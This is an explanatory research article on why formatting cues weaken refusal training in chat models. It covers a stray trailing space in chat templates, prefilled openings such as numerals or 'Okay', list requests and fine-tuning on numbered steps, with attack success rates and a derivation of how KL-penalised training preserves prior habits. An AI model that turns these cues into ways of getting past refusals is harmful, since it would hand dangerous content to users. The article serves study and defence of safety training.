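# Why list-making and other formatting habits can override refusal training in language models

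## Background: how a chat model learns to format and to refuse

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's requests and to decline some of them. When a user asks for help with building a weapon, the model should reply with a short apology and perhaps a reason. Refusal training is the fine-tuning that teaches it to do so, but it does not always work. Methods of getting around it are called jailbreaks, and many disguise the request with a role-play story, a rarely spoken language or a long string of machine-optimised characters. In another kind of failure, the harmful request is stated plainly, but something pushes the model towards a familiar output format, often a numbered list, and the model writes the list instead of refusing.

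Researchers measure such failures with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. To judge whether a response counts as an answer, they may search it for refusal phrases like "I cannot" or use a second language model.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a request x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

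P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on what the model has already written, so the opening, the first few tokens of the answer, affects everything that follows. An answer that starts with "I'm unable" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "1." as a list. The formula has no separate step for deciding whether to answer. Newer models that write out their reasoning first can consider a request before answering, but they produce the reasoning by the same procedure.

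### What each stage of training teaches

Few developers publish the data behind these probabilities, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training for the institute's Olmo 3 models in enough detail for a reader to count the examples.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token from 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs and other documents. A model picks up formats during this stage. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. The formats include listicles, FAQ pages, tutorials, legal notices and creative writing, and *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) lists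 them all.

Wettig and colleagues then measured how strongly a page's topic is related to its format. They used 2I(T;F) / (H(T) + H(F)), where I is the information that topic T and format F share and H is the uncertainty in each. The measure runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete overlap, and they found a value of about 0.10. Some formats go with particular topics, as documentation does with software, but the web has tutorials on most subjects. A model can therefore learn how a numbered list continues without tying lists to any one subject. This presumably holds for dangerous subjects too, so far as the text covers them. Pretraining leaves the model with a prior, which is the probability it gives to an output before safety training. A formatting habit is a strong prior towards one output format in a given context. Pretraining has no step that teaches refusal.

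Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as lacking a standard definition. In practice, mid-training uses a smaller and more specialised mix of data than pretraining, with more mathematics, code and sample instructions. Olmo 3's mix had 100 billion tokens and drew on the instruction data of an earlier project, Tülu 3. Those data include safety prompts, so the mix probably contains a few refusals, although the stage has other aims.

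Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a text-continuing model to answer requests by training it on requests paired with good answers. For harmful requests, the good answer is usually a refusal. SFT also teaches formatting through requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a set number of bullet points. Next, preference tuning uses two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives rewards for them. For Olmo 3's precise-format requests, the reward is 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

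For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version without written-out reasoning, the counts from Ettinger and colleagues add up like this (a higher safety score is better):

| Stage | All prompts | Precise-format prompts | Safety prompts | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,152,112 | 136,833 | 110,295 | 89.5 |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 | 41,724 | 26,671 | 89.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 38,000 | none listed | 87.6 |

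The later stages move the safety score by only a couple of points, so this model learns most of what it knows about refusing by the end of SFT. Training on exact formats continues to the end. Reinforcement learning has no dedicated safety dataset, though its general chat data may include some safety prompts.

Format training does not always erode safety. In the same project, the team ran reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 2,300 steps instead of 750. The model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The overall safety score doesn't show how the model responds when a harmful request also asks for a list, so formatting and refusal could still conflict in those cases.

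Preference tuning also affects format because the people and models that judge answers favour lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers so that mainly the structure changed. Preference models, which score answers in place of people, chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People showed a weaker preference for structure. In a sample of the data behind some of those models, annotators picked the structured answer in 65.5% of the cases where only one of the two had structure. Very little data can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), mixing in 0.7% list-favouring examples raised one reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The problem persists. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a new test made of pairs in which people had rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting.

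Refusals have a format too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a boilerplate statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains the danger. The statement hardly varies, so a model can learn it as a stock opening, much as it learned to start lists with a number. Developers now have an alternative to refusal training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but trained GPT-5 Thinking on safe completions, an approach that focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether to accept or refuse the request.

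This training follows pretraining on a much larger body of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family (SFT and everything after it) at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. A stage this short can evidently turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the ratio doesn't determine whether earlier habits or refusal training will prevail. It does mean that the model learns to refuse only after it has picked up strong patterns in how texts continue.

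### Tokenizers and chat templates

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together. In English a space usually comes before a word, so the space merges into the word and is rarely a token on its own. In an example from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), "Hello wor" becomes the token "Hello" and the token " wor", with its space attached. Punctuation merges too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model, reports that brackets merge into hundreds of vocabulary tokens.

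The end of a prompt forces a token boundary, which can mislead the model. *SuperBPE* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model trains on the strings AA, AB and BB in equal shares, with a tokenizer that merges AB into one token. Half of the strings that begin with A continue with B, but the model has never seen A and B as separate tokens in that order, so it always predicts another A when a prompt ends in A. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) finds that the same problem is common in ordinary use, in languages where spaces do not reliably separate units of meaning. A trailing character that a person would not notice can therefore put the model in an unusual context and change its predictions about what comes next.

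The end of the prompt depends on the chat template, the fixed text and markers around a user's message. The markers are usually special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. For the harmless request "Create a list of healthy snacks", according to the template in *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), the open model Qwen3 receives a single sequence of tokens: a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the request, a marker that closes the turn, another line break, the opening marker again, the word "assistant" and a line break. If the user has switched reasoning off, the input ends with a pair of markers around an empty reasoning section and a final line break, and the next token is the first token of the answer.

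Vicuna, an open model from 2023, used a plain-text chat template with a few lines about a helpful and polite assistant, followed by "USER:", the request, and "ASSISTANT:". A model learns to refuse within one such template, so small departures from it may matter. Yet Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that only four of the open models they studied came with a paper that described the training template. By contrast, *Apertus 1.5* documents the one difference between its released template and the training one, a short default system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message).

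Some models are also trained with chat markers for longer than others. Ettinger and colleagues tried the markers in mid-training and dropped them because the model then kept writing them into its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes introducing chat markers in mid-training, after a warm-up for the larger model.

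### Format, style and grammar

Studies of this subject vary output format, style and grammar, often under one name. Output format is the shape of the answer, such as a list, a table or JSON (a notation that programs read). Style is the way the answer is written, for example as a poem or a legal document. Grammar is the way the request is phrased, for example as a command, a question or a conditional sentence.

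*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), the source of the healthy snacks example, treats both "create a list" and "write a poem" as style patterns, the parts of a request that set the form of the answer. This grouping is reasonable for a first survey, but a request for a numbered list nearly fixes the first token of the answer, unlike a request for a poem, so the two may affect refusal differently.

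A request's grammar is less closely related to formatting, but it can also weaken refusal. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 models. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts drew a harmful answer. The conditional was the most effective form on every model, raising the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 to 71 percentage points over the command. They trace the weakness to training data, where between 81% and 87% of the English prompts they classified in Olmo 3's post-training stages end in a command. The weakness first appears after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

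Xiao and colleagues found that style patterns such as "create a list of" raise the attack success rate (ASR) of most models. The grammar results alone would suggest that refusals hold up well against such wording, because it is a command. The findings can both be right because they rest on different comparisons. Xiao and colleagues delete the style pattern, so "Create a list of healthy snacks" becomes the bare phrase "healthy snacks", which changes the grammar along with the format. Their separate experiment with synthetic style patterns also supports their finding. Even so, attributing the effect to the list format requires a comparison that keeps the grammar constant, and evidence about poems or conditionals does not necessarily apply to lists.

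### Three routes to a refusal

A formatting cue at the start of the answer can affect whether a model refuses. If an engineer copying a chat template by hand accidentally leaves a space after the assistant's label, every request ends in a token that was rare in the model's training. Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of this space in Vicuna through an error in another experiment. Deliberate tests then showed that, with the space added, Vicuna and two other open models from 2023, Guanaco and Mistral, usually began their answers to harmful requests with a number.

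A more ordinary way to get a model to write a list is to ask for one. Users do this because lists are handy, without trying to get around a refusal.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the data is harmless. A firm might, for example, tune a finished chat model on its own help-desk answers, all of them written in numbered steps. Xiao and colleagues found that a model tuned on lists became more likely to answer harmful requests for lists. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers, and found that harmless data weakened refusals faster when it was wrapped in the chat template.

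The maintainer of the serving software controls one of these routes, the user another, and whoever tunes the model the third. The routes can also combine, as when a user asks the help-desk model for a list. In all three cases, the request is still just as harmful, and nobody has disguised it. Neither a stray space nor a firm's preference for numbered steps affects how dangerous a request is, so why would a formatting habit change whether the model refuses?

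## Finding the formats a model starts by default, and where it learned them

How an answer opens strongly influences whether it becomes a list or a refusal, so the search for a formatting habit that weakens refusal begins with the probabilities the model assigns to different openings.

### Reading the start of the answer

The search takes four steps and needs access to the model's token probabilities. The first step is to run a set of requests through the exact chat template and record the most probable tokens after the assistant's label, without generating whole answers. If a numeral is the most probable token for a request that leaves the format open, that suggests the model starts numbered lists by default. The same result means little for "Create a list of healthy snacks", because that request asks for a list.

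The next step is to change only one neutral detail of the template, such as a trailing space or line break, and compare the k most probable tokens before and after the change. If T and T′ are the two sets of tokens, their overlap is |T ∩ T′| / k, which is 1 when the sets match and 0 when they share no tokens. A low overlap means the detail affects how the model starts its answers. The last step is to look up where that detail usually occurs in the training text and what follows it there.

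A single token doesn't always identify a format, since a word like "I" can begin an apology or a story. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, therefore rank openings of two or three tokens. They use beam search, which extends only the most probable partial sequences at each step, and average the probabilities over 100 prompts. They tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which is the model before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On harmful prompts, a word of agreement ranked among the top three openings and "I'm sorry" ranked sixth. On harmless prompts, the word of agreement ranked twelfth and the apology was no longer on the list. The ranking shows which openings a small change could make the most probable.

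For the look-up, a sample of text is enough if the detail is common. Rarer details need an index of the whole collection. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that counts any sequence of tokens in open collections of up to 3 trillion tokens. It keeps every position in the text sorted by what comes next, so all occurrences of a sequence sit side by side and the engine only has to find the first and the last. Two counts give the probability of a token w after a sequence s in the data:

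P(w | s) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

If s is a lone space token, the formula gives the share of those spaces that are followed by each digit. The index must use the same tokenizer as the model under study, because another tokenizer may merge the same space into a word. The engine's developers built a second index for models with a different tokenizer.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models for exact matches with an answer. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the institute as saying that the tool works with Olmo 3. It would miss a list marker such as "1.", because a match can't run past a full stop or a line break, and the tool keeps only the passages made of the least common words. The developers also warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer.

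Defaults differ between models, so they have to be identified separately for each one. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT tends to put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude writes plainer lists. A default is the format a model uses when nothing in the context calls for another, so instructions can override it. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics. When also told to write in plain prose, eleven of the models dropped lists, headings and bold text entirely, and the twelfth used almost none.

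### A space left by accident

The stray space in Vicuna's template is the best-documented case of this kind. Lin and colleagues found it by mistake, then tested a range of models on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with and without a space at the end of the template. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same answer each time. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. When they read 80 of the answers, their own labels matched the keyword method's on 74, though such a small check can miss weaknesses in that method.

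The table shows each smaller model's attack success rate (ASR) and its most common type of first token after the space was added.

| Model | ASR without the space | ASR with the space | Most common first token with the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | numeral (82%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | numeral (98%) |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | numeral (97%) |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% | whitespace (100%) |
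| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | letters (82%) |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | punctuation (100%) |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | whitespace (100%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | letters (100%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% | other (100%) |

Larger models were not immune. The ASR of Mixtral-8x7B rose from 22% to 79%, and that of Qwen2-72B from 0% to 37%.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but refusals that depend on the template still occur. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which STAR-1, a safety-tuned reasoning model, refuses harmful requests when its template is intact and answers them when the template's markers are gone. These are single transcripts, so they don't show how often this happens.

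The effect of the space depended on its position, according to the appendices of an earlier version of the study, from July 2024. When Lin and colleagues put the space at the start of Vicuna's template, just before the request, or just after it, the ASR stayed at 3%, the same as with no extra space. Doubling the spaces between the parts of the template also left it at 3%. Only a space at the very end, directly before the answer, raised it to 100%. Most of the models, though not Mistral, also gave more harmful answers under another model's template, even without a stray space. An engineer who swaps one model for another and forgets to change the template would create this mismatch.

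The models still worked with the space added. Mistral's score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 38.7% to 36.3%, a far smaller change than the one in its refusals.

The overlap measure gave similar results for most models. At k = 100, Llama-2 and Llama-3 kept almost all of their most probable first tokens when the space appeared, while the affected models kept few. Looking only at the top token can miss a change. For one request, Falcon's most probable first token was a line break both with and without the space, but the next two changed from the word "This" and a space to a pair of symbols. MPT's overlap was among the lowest, yet its ASR rose by only six points. A low overlap therefore shows that the likely first tokens have changed, but finding out whether refusals fail still takes a test with harmful requests.

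### Why a number follows a lone space

Because tokenizers usually merge a space into the word after it, a space on its own suggests that the next token won't be an ordinary word. *Are you going to finish that?* demonstrates the effect with a cut-off word. Given "natural language processin", the small model Llama 3.2 1B gives the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002, because it has nearly always seen "processing" as a single token. In the paper's main experiments, on recent models, ending a prompt inside a token typically cuts the probability of the right continuation about a thousandfold, and larger models do no better. These results show that the tokenizer problem still exists in 2026, though the experiments don't measure refusals.

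This reasoning suggests that a stray space can weaken a refusal even when no list is involved. A refusal normally opens with a word such as "I", and the usual token for that word includes a leading space. After a stray space, that token would produce two spaces in a row, which is rare in ordinary text, so the refusal's usual opening becomes less likely and other openings more likely.

To find out what usually follows a lone space, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages, through the tokenizers of the open models they tested. For most tokenizers, between 96% and 100% of the tokens after a lone space were numeric. Falcon's was the outlier, with 53% numeric and 34% punctuation. Numbers probably dominate because many tokenizers separate digits from the space before them, so a phrase like "in 2019" leaves a space standing alone. C4 is only a stand-in for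 the models' training data, which most of the developers have not published.

A number in running text is usually a date, a price or a quantity, and a numbered list normally starts on a new line. The C4 counts therefore explain why a model would write a digit after the space, but not why a list should follow. At the start of an answer, though, a digit has few other uses. Chat data strengthens the link between the digit and a list. For the July 2024 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues searched ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, for answers containing "1." as part of a list. They found it in 99,367 of 365,184 answers, or about 27%. The copy they searched had no refusals, so every one of those lists was in an answer that complied. A model tuned on such data is trained on a great many lists, hardly any of which end in a refusal.

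Preference tuning may add to the habit because it is biased towards lists. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that people and GPT-4 also favour an affirmative tone. But tuning is not the only source, since Freeburg counted 28 pieces of formatting in ten samples from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Ten samples from one model are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that models learn the format in pretraining and use it more after later stages of training.

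### How far the list explanation reaches

If the space works by triggering a list, the first token of the answer should become a numeral. None of the nine smaller models began its answers with a numeral without the space, but Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral nearly always did with it. Their ASRs also rose by 37 to 97 points, so the explanation fits these three models well.

It fits the others less well. ChatGLM's ASR rose by 54 points, yet its answers began mostly with letters. Llama and MPT began with whitespace, and Falcon is listed under punctuation, although the worked example above has it starting with a line break. A tally of first tokens would miss a list that started a token or two later, for instance after a line break. But some sample answers clearly weren't lists, such as one from Vicuna that began like a news bulletin and one from ChatGLM that began like an email. The study's 2024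 abstract attributes the failure to lists, while the final abstract uses the phrase "lists or other formatted responses".

Other characters weaken the explanation further. In the appendices to the 2024 version, several punctuation marks at the end of the template raised Vicuna's ASR above 80%, and a number of single letters raised it to 99% or 100%. But a tab gave 6%, a colon 7% and a pair of spaces 21%. When Lin and colleagues repeated the C4 analysis for other effective characters, these tended to come before numbers only with the Falcon and Llama-3 tokenizers, and before letters with those of ChatGLM, Llama-2 and Mistral. A habit of following these characters with digits therefore can't explain their effect. Lin and colleagues also noticed that these characters produced more gibberish, which a keyword judge counts as harmful, so their ASRs may be too high.

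Two commercial models of the time allow a more direct test, because their interfaces let a user supply the start of the answer. A stray space did not raise the ASR of either model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 19% to 15%. A numeral raised the rates to 28% and 58%, so the beginning of a list can weaken refusal even in a model where a space does not. But a single ordinary letter raised Claude's rate slightly more than the numeral did, to 33%, and a word of agreement raised it to 68%. For GPT-3.5, the numeral was the most effective of the twelve supplied openings, while the word of agreement had no effect or even strengthened refusal a little.

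The Llama rows in the table also need care, because the 2024 version links its entries for Llama-7B and Llama3-8B to base models, which have had no refusal training. If the final study used the same files, Llama-3's low ASR is weak evidence of how well refusal training withstands a stray space.

The results suggest that an unusual last token moves the model away from the contexts in which it learned to refuse, and the model falls back on whatever it learned to write after that token. For three models this was a numbered list, and for the rest it was some other kind of text that can't be identified from the first token alone.

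The 2024 version also offers a mathematical argument for why one token can matter so much. A transformer model combines information from earlier positions through attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. The weight that the last position gives to position j is

A_j = exp(sᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(sᵀHx_r)

where s is the vector for the added token, x_j is the vector at position j and H is a matrix learned in training. Suppose that a few vectors in the input carry the information needed to recognise a harmful request. One can choose s so that sᵀHx is 0 for each of them, which fixes the top of the fraction at 1. Making s longer then increases the added token's own term in the sum, and the weight on the important positions shrinks towards 0. The proof requires fewer important vectors than the model has dimensions and a matrix H that is positive definite, meaning that sᵀHs is above 0 for every non-zero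 s. It also allows s to be any vector at all, whereas a tokenizer offers a fixed vocabulary, and it covers one attention step in a model that has many. So it shows that a single token could in principle blot out the harmful part of a request, and leaves open whether a space does.

### Retraining Vicuna to expect the space

Lin and colleagues could use Llama-2 to test the role of training. The space did not harm Llama-2, and the tokenizer alone can't explain this because Vicuna and Guanaco use the same one. By default, Llama-2 began every answer with a space. The researchers suspected that something in its fine-tuning had taught it to do so, and that this protected it.

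They therefore fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B for ten passes each on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with answers. One copy trained on the original samples, and the other on the same samples with a space token added in front. With the stray space in the template, the attack success rate was 99% for the copy trained on the original samples and 23% for the copy trained with the added space. The two runs differed only in the space, so the drop must come from what the model learned to write after it. LIMA is a general instruction set, so the second copy apparently recovered most of its refusals just by learning that ordinary answers can follow a lone space.

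This is the strongest evidence in the study because it changes the suspected cause, not just the prompt. But the ASR of 23% is still well above the 3% that Vicuna had without a stray space, and other punctuation marks still worked against the retrained copy. The test also compares only the rates of harmful answers, not their formats, so it can't show whether the extra spaces weakened the link between a space and a list or just made the space familiar.

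Llama-2 may have been unaffected by the stray space only because it already begins its answers with the same token. If so, adding the space just supplies the first token the model would have written, and under greedy decoding the answer can't change. Mistral and the original Llama also began with whitespace, though, and the stray space affected both. The tally counts spaces and line breaks together, so it doesn't show which one each model wrote.

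### Editing the data a model learns from

Vicuna was retrained after its chat tuning, and nobody could edit the pretraining text that first linked spaces with numbers. Researchers can run that kind of experiment on Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute has released the model's data and intermediate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used them in October 2026 to study how the opening of an answer affects the reasoning that follows. They supplied the opening themselves, so they could measure how the model continues from a given opening separately from how likely it is to produce that opening.

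Supplying Olmo-3-7B with an opening that ended in "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, from 42% to 78%. "Okay" also began 83% of the step-by-step reasoning examples in the model's mid-training data. Searching training data for an opening can turn up matches like this, but this one could be a coincidence.

To test it, the researchers repeated the first 10 billion tokens of mid-training on three versions of the data, with the same starting checkpoint, document order and random seed. The first version was the original. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short quiz documents. The table gives the MATH-500 accuracy for each version.

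| Training data | No opening supplied | "Okay" supplied | "Chicken" supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| The same, with "Okay," in place of "Question:" | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

A model trained on the original data tended to write about chicken nuggets when it had to begin with "Chicken". A model trained on the edited data solved the problem it was given, and in most other contexts it still used the word to mean a bird or a food. The effect held over the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with "Chicken" accuracy at 18.2% on the original data and 76.9% on the edited data. It also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer. Accuracy also rose when no opening was supplied, and the study doesn't establish why.

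When the researchers removed "Okay" from the mid-training data, its probability at the start of a paragraph fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when they supplied the word themselves, it worked as well as before, because pretraining had already linked it with reasoning and removing later examples left that link intact. The effect disappeared only when they gave the word a new use, as the start of a quiz question. If lists behave the same way, removing them from the tuning data would make a model start fewer lists without changing what it does once a list has begun.

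The study also shows that counting can miss openings that affect accuracy. "Hmm" began only 13 of the 148,607 reasoning examples, so a look-up would have given no reason to suspect it, yet it raised accuracy on the original data about as much as "Okay" did. Position matters too, as it did for the stray space. In SmolLM3, after "Okay" had replaced the question labels, supplying it at the start of a paragraph gave an accuracy of 2.4%, compared with 25.0% when it came after the marker that opens a reasoning section.

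Later training can strengthen an existing opening. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the probability that Olmo would open with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. The researchers then swapped openings between the base model and the trained model. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's, so most of the gain came from the first few tokens. These experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, whereas commercial models go through more training stages.

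### The same word with different spacing

Wang and colleagues then tested whether openings also affect refusal. They used XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones in similar language, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The model was again the base version of Olmo-3-7B, with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels instead of a chat template. They sampled eight answers to each request, and a classifier called WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

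With no opening supplied, 27.3% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful. The share rose to 42.4% when the researchers supplied "Okay" on the same line as the assistant's label, and fell to 0.2% when they put it at the start of a new paragraph. The model refused about 38% of harmful requests with the same-line form and 82% with the new paragraph. It refused only about 4% of harmless requests after the new paragraph. A further comparison kept the comma after "Okay" in both forms and changed only what came before the word. The result was almost the same as in the first comparison, so the difference comes from the spacing.

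Judging by the answers, a paragraph break after "Okay" led the model to write as it would in a reasoning example, describing the request and sometimes remarking that it was illegal. When the answer continued on the same line, "Okay" seems to have worked as agreement, and the model went on to give instructions. WildGuard's harmful label also covers answers that merely repeat the request or begin to comply, so 42.4% overstates the share of usable instructions. Even so, the paragraph break accounts for a gap of 42 percentage points in answers labeled harmful.

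The model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token, only partly distinguish the two forms. The researchers compared these states with those from different kinds of training document. On average over an answer, both forms moved the model's states closer to those from reasoning examples, even though one form led to refusals and the other to harmful answers. At the word itself, all of the nearest matches for the new-paragraph form came from reasoning examples, compared with a quarter for the same-line form. A smaller gap remained later in the answer. The comparison measures only similarity, so it can't show that those documents caused the behaviour.

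The pattern is also specific to Olmo. In the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the new-paragraph form of "Okay" made the models refuse harmful requests less often. A template that protects one model could weaken another, so it is worth repeating the whole search whenever the model changes.

These experiments tested a base model rather than a finished chat model, and a base model has had no dedicated refusal training for a habit to override. The researchers edited only data about reasoning, and their refusal results come from giving an unedited model different openings. *Refuse without Refusal*, which reported its results in September 2026, comes closer to the missing experiment because it changed the safety-tuning data. It added the phrase "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety-tuning answer, where the rest of the answer explained why the request was dangerous. The phrase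 has nothing to do with safety, but models trained on it refused more harmless requests than models trained on the explanations alone. The models had learned to link the opening with refusal simply because the two always appeared together.

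## Working out when a formatting habit outweighs refusal training

Once an engineer knows which formats a model starts by default, the next step is to find out whether a harmful answer would follow if one of those openings came back. That depends on two probabilities, and refusal training can change one of them while barely touching the other. Wang and colleagues write the split as

p(opening, rest | request) = p(opening | request) × p(rest | request, opening)

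The first factor is the chance that the model starts its answer in a given way, and the second is the chance of a given continuation after that start.

A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose that, before refusal training, a model starts a list in response to 80% of harmful requests, and 95% of those lists supply the harmful content. The model then gives harmful lists in response to 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the requests. Refusal training cuts the list openings to 1%, but 95% of the lists that do start are still harmful. The harmful share drops to just under 1%, and the model looks safe in an ordinary test. Then a cue, such as a user's request for a list or a space left in the template, restores the list openings to 80%, and the harmful share returns to 76%. If training had also cut the proportion of lists that supply harmful content to 5%, the same cue would have raised the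 harmful share to only 4%.

A cue can shift both factors because it changes the text the model reads, so an engineer has to measure both with the cue in place. The engineer can calculate the first from the model's token probabilities. To measure the second, the engineer supplies the list opening, lets the model continue and has a judge label the answers.

### How a KL penalty preserves old habits

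How strong must a cue be to undo refusal training? A simplified account of reinforcement learning gives an exact answer. In this kind of training, developers reward good answers but subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request x, training looks for the model π that maximises

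Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The reward is r, the starting model is π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the best possible model would give the single highest-rewarded answer every time, and its writing would lose all variety. To find the best model with the penalty, fix one request and require the probabilities to add up to 1, using a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

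r(x,y) − β (log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) and collecting everything that doesn't depend on the answer into a constant Z(x) gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Korbak and colleagues work with whole texts and don't condition on a request. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation for a fixed request and describes the result as the starting model tilted by the reward. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the starting model π₀ is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Every answer starts with some probability under π₀, and a very likely answer needs a lot of evidence against it to become unlikely.

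Because Z(x) is the same for every answer to a request, it cancels when one divides the probability of a harmful list by that of a refusal:

log [π*(list|x) / π*(refusal|x)] = log [π₀(list|x) / π₀(refusal|x)] − Δ

Here Δ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying, divided by β. "List" and "refusal" each stand for a group of answers. The equation is exact if all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If they don't, the equation has to weight each group's prior probability by the average of exp(r/β) within that group.

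Suppose that Δ is 6. Training then divides the odds of compliance by e⁶, which is about 403. If the starting model favours compliance by 10 to 1 when the request is worded plainly, the trained model's odds are 10/403, so it complies about 2% of the time. Now suppose a user asks for the same thing as a list, and the starting model favours compliance by 5,000 to 1. The request is equally harmful, so the reward gap is unchanged, but the trained model's odds are now 5,000/403, or about 12 to 1, and it complies about 93% of the time. ASR inflation, the rise in attack success rate (ASR) from adding the style pattern, is about 90 percentage points.

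The table gives the compliance rate for other combinations.

| Prior odds of compliance | Δ = 6 | Δ = 9 | Δ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 400 to 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 to 1 | 93% | 38% | 3% |

The formatting habit outweighs refusal training when the natural logarithm of the prior odds exceeds Δ. Near that point, small changes in either quantity have a large effect on compliance. Preference models tend to favour lists, and if that bias raises the reward for a harmful list by β, Δ falls from 6 to 5. At prior odds of 400 to 1, compliance then rises from 50% to 73%.

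The same formula applies to the continuation after an opening. Ordinary text very rarely switches to a refusal once a harmful list has begun. If the starting model's odds against that switch are 10,000 to 1, a gap of 6 only reduces them to about 25 to 1, so the model would still finish the harmful list 96% of the time. Even when this kind of training is done perfectly, it can therefore leave the second factor high.

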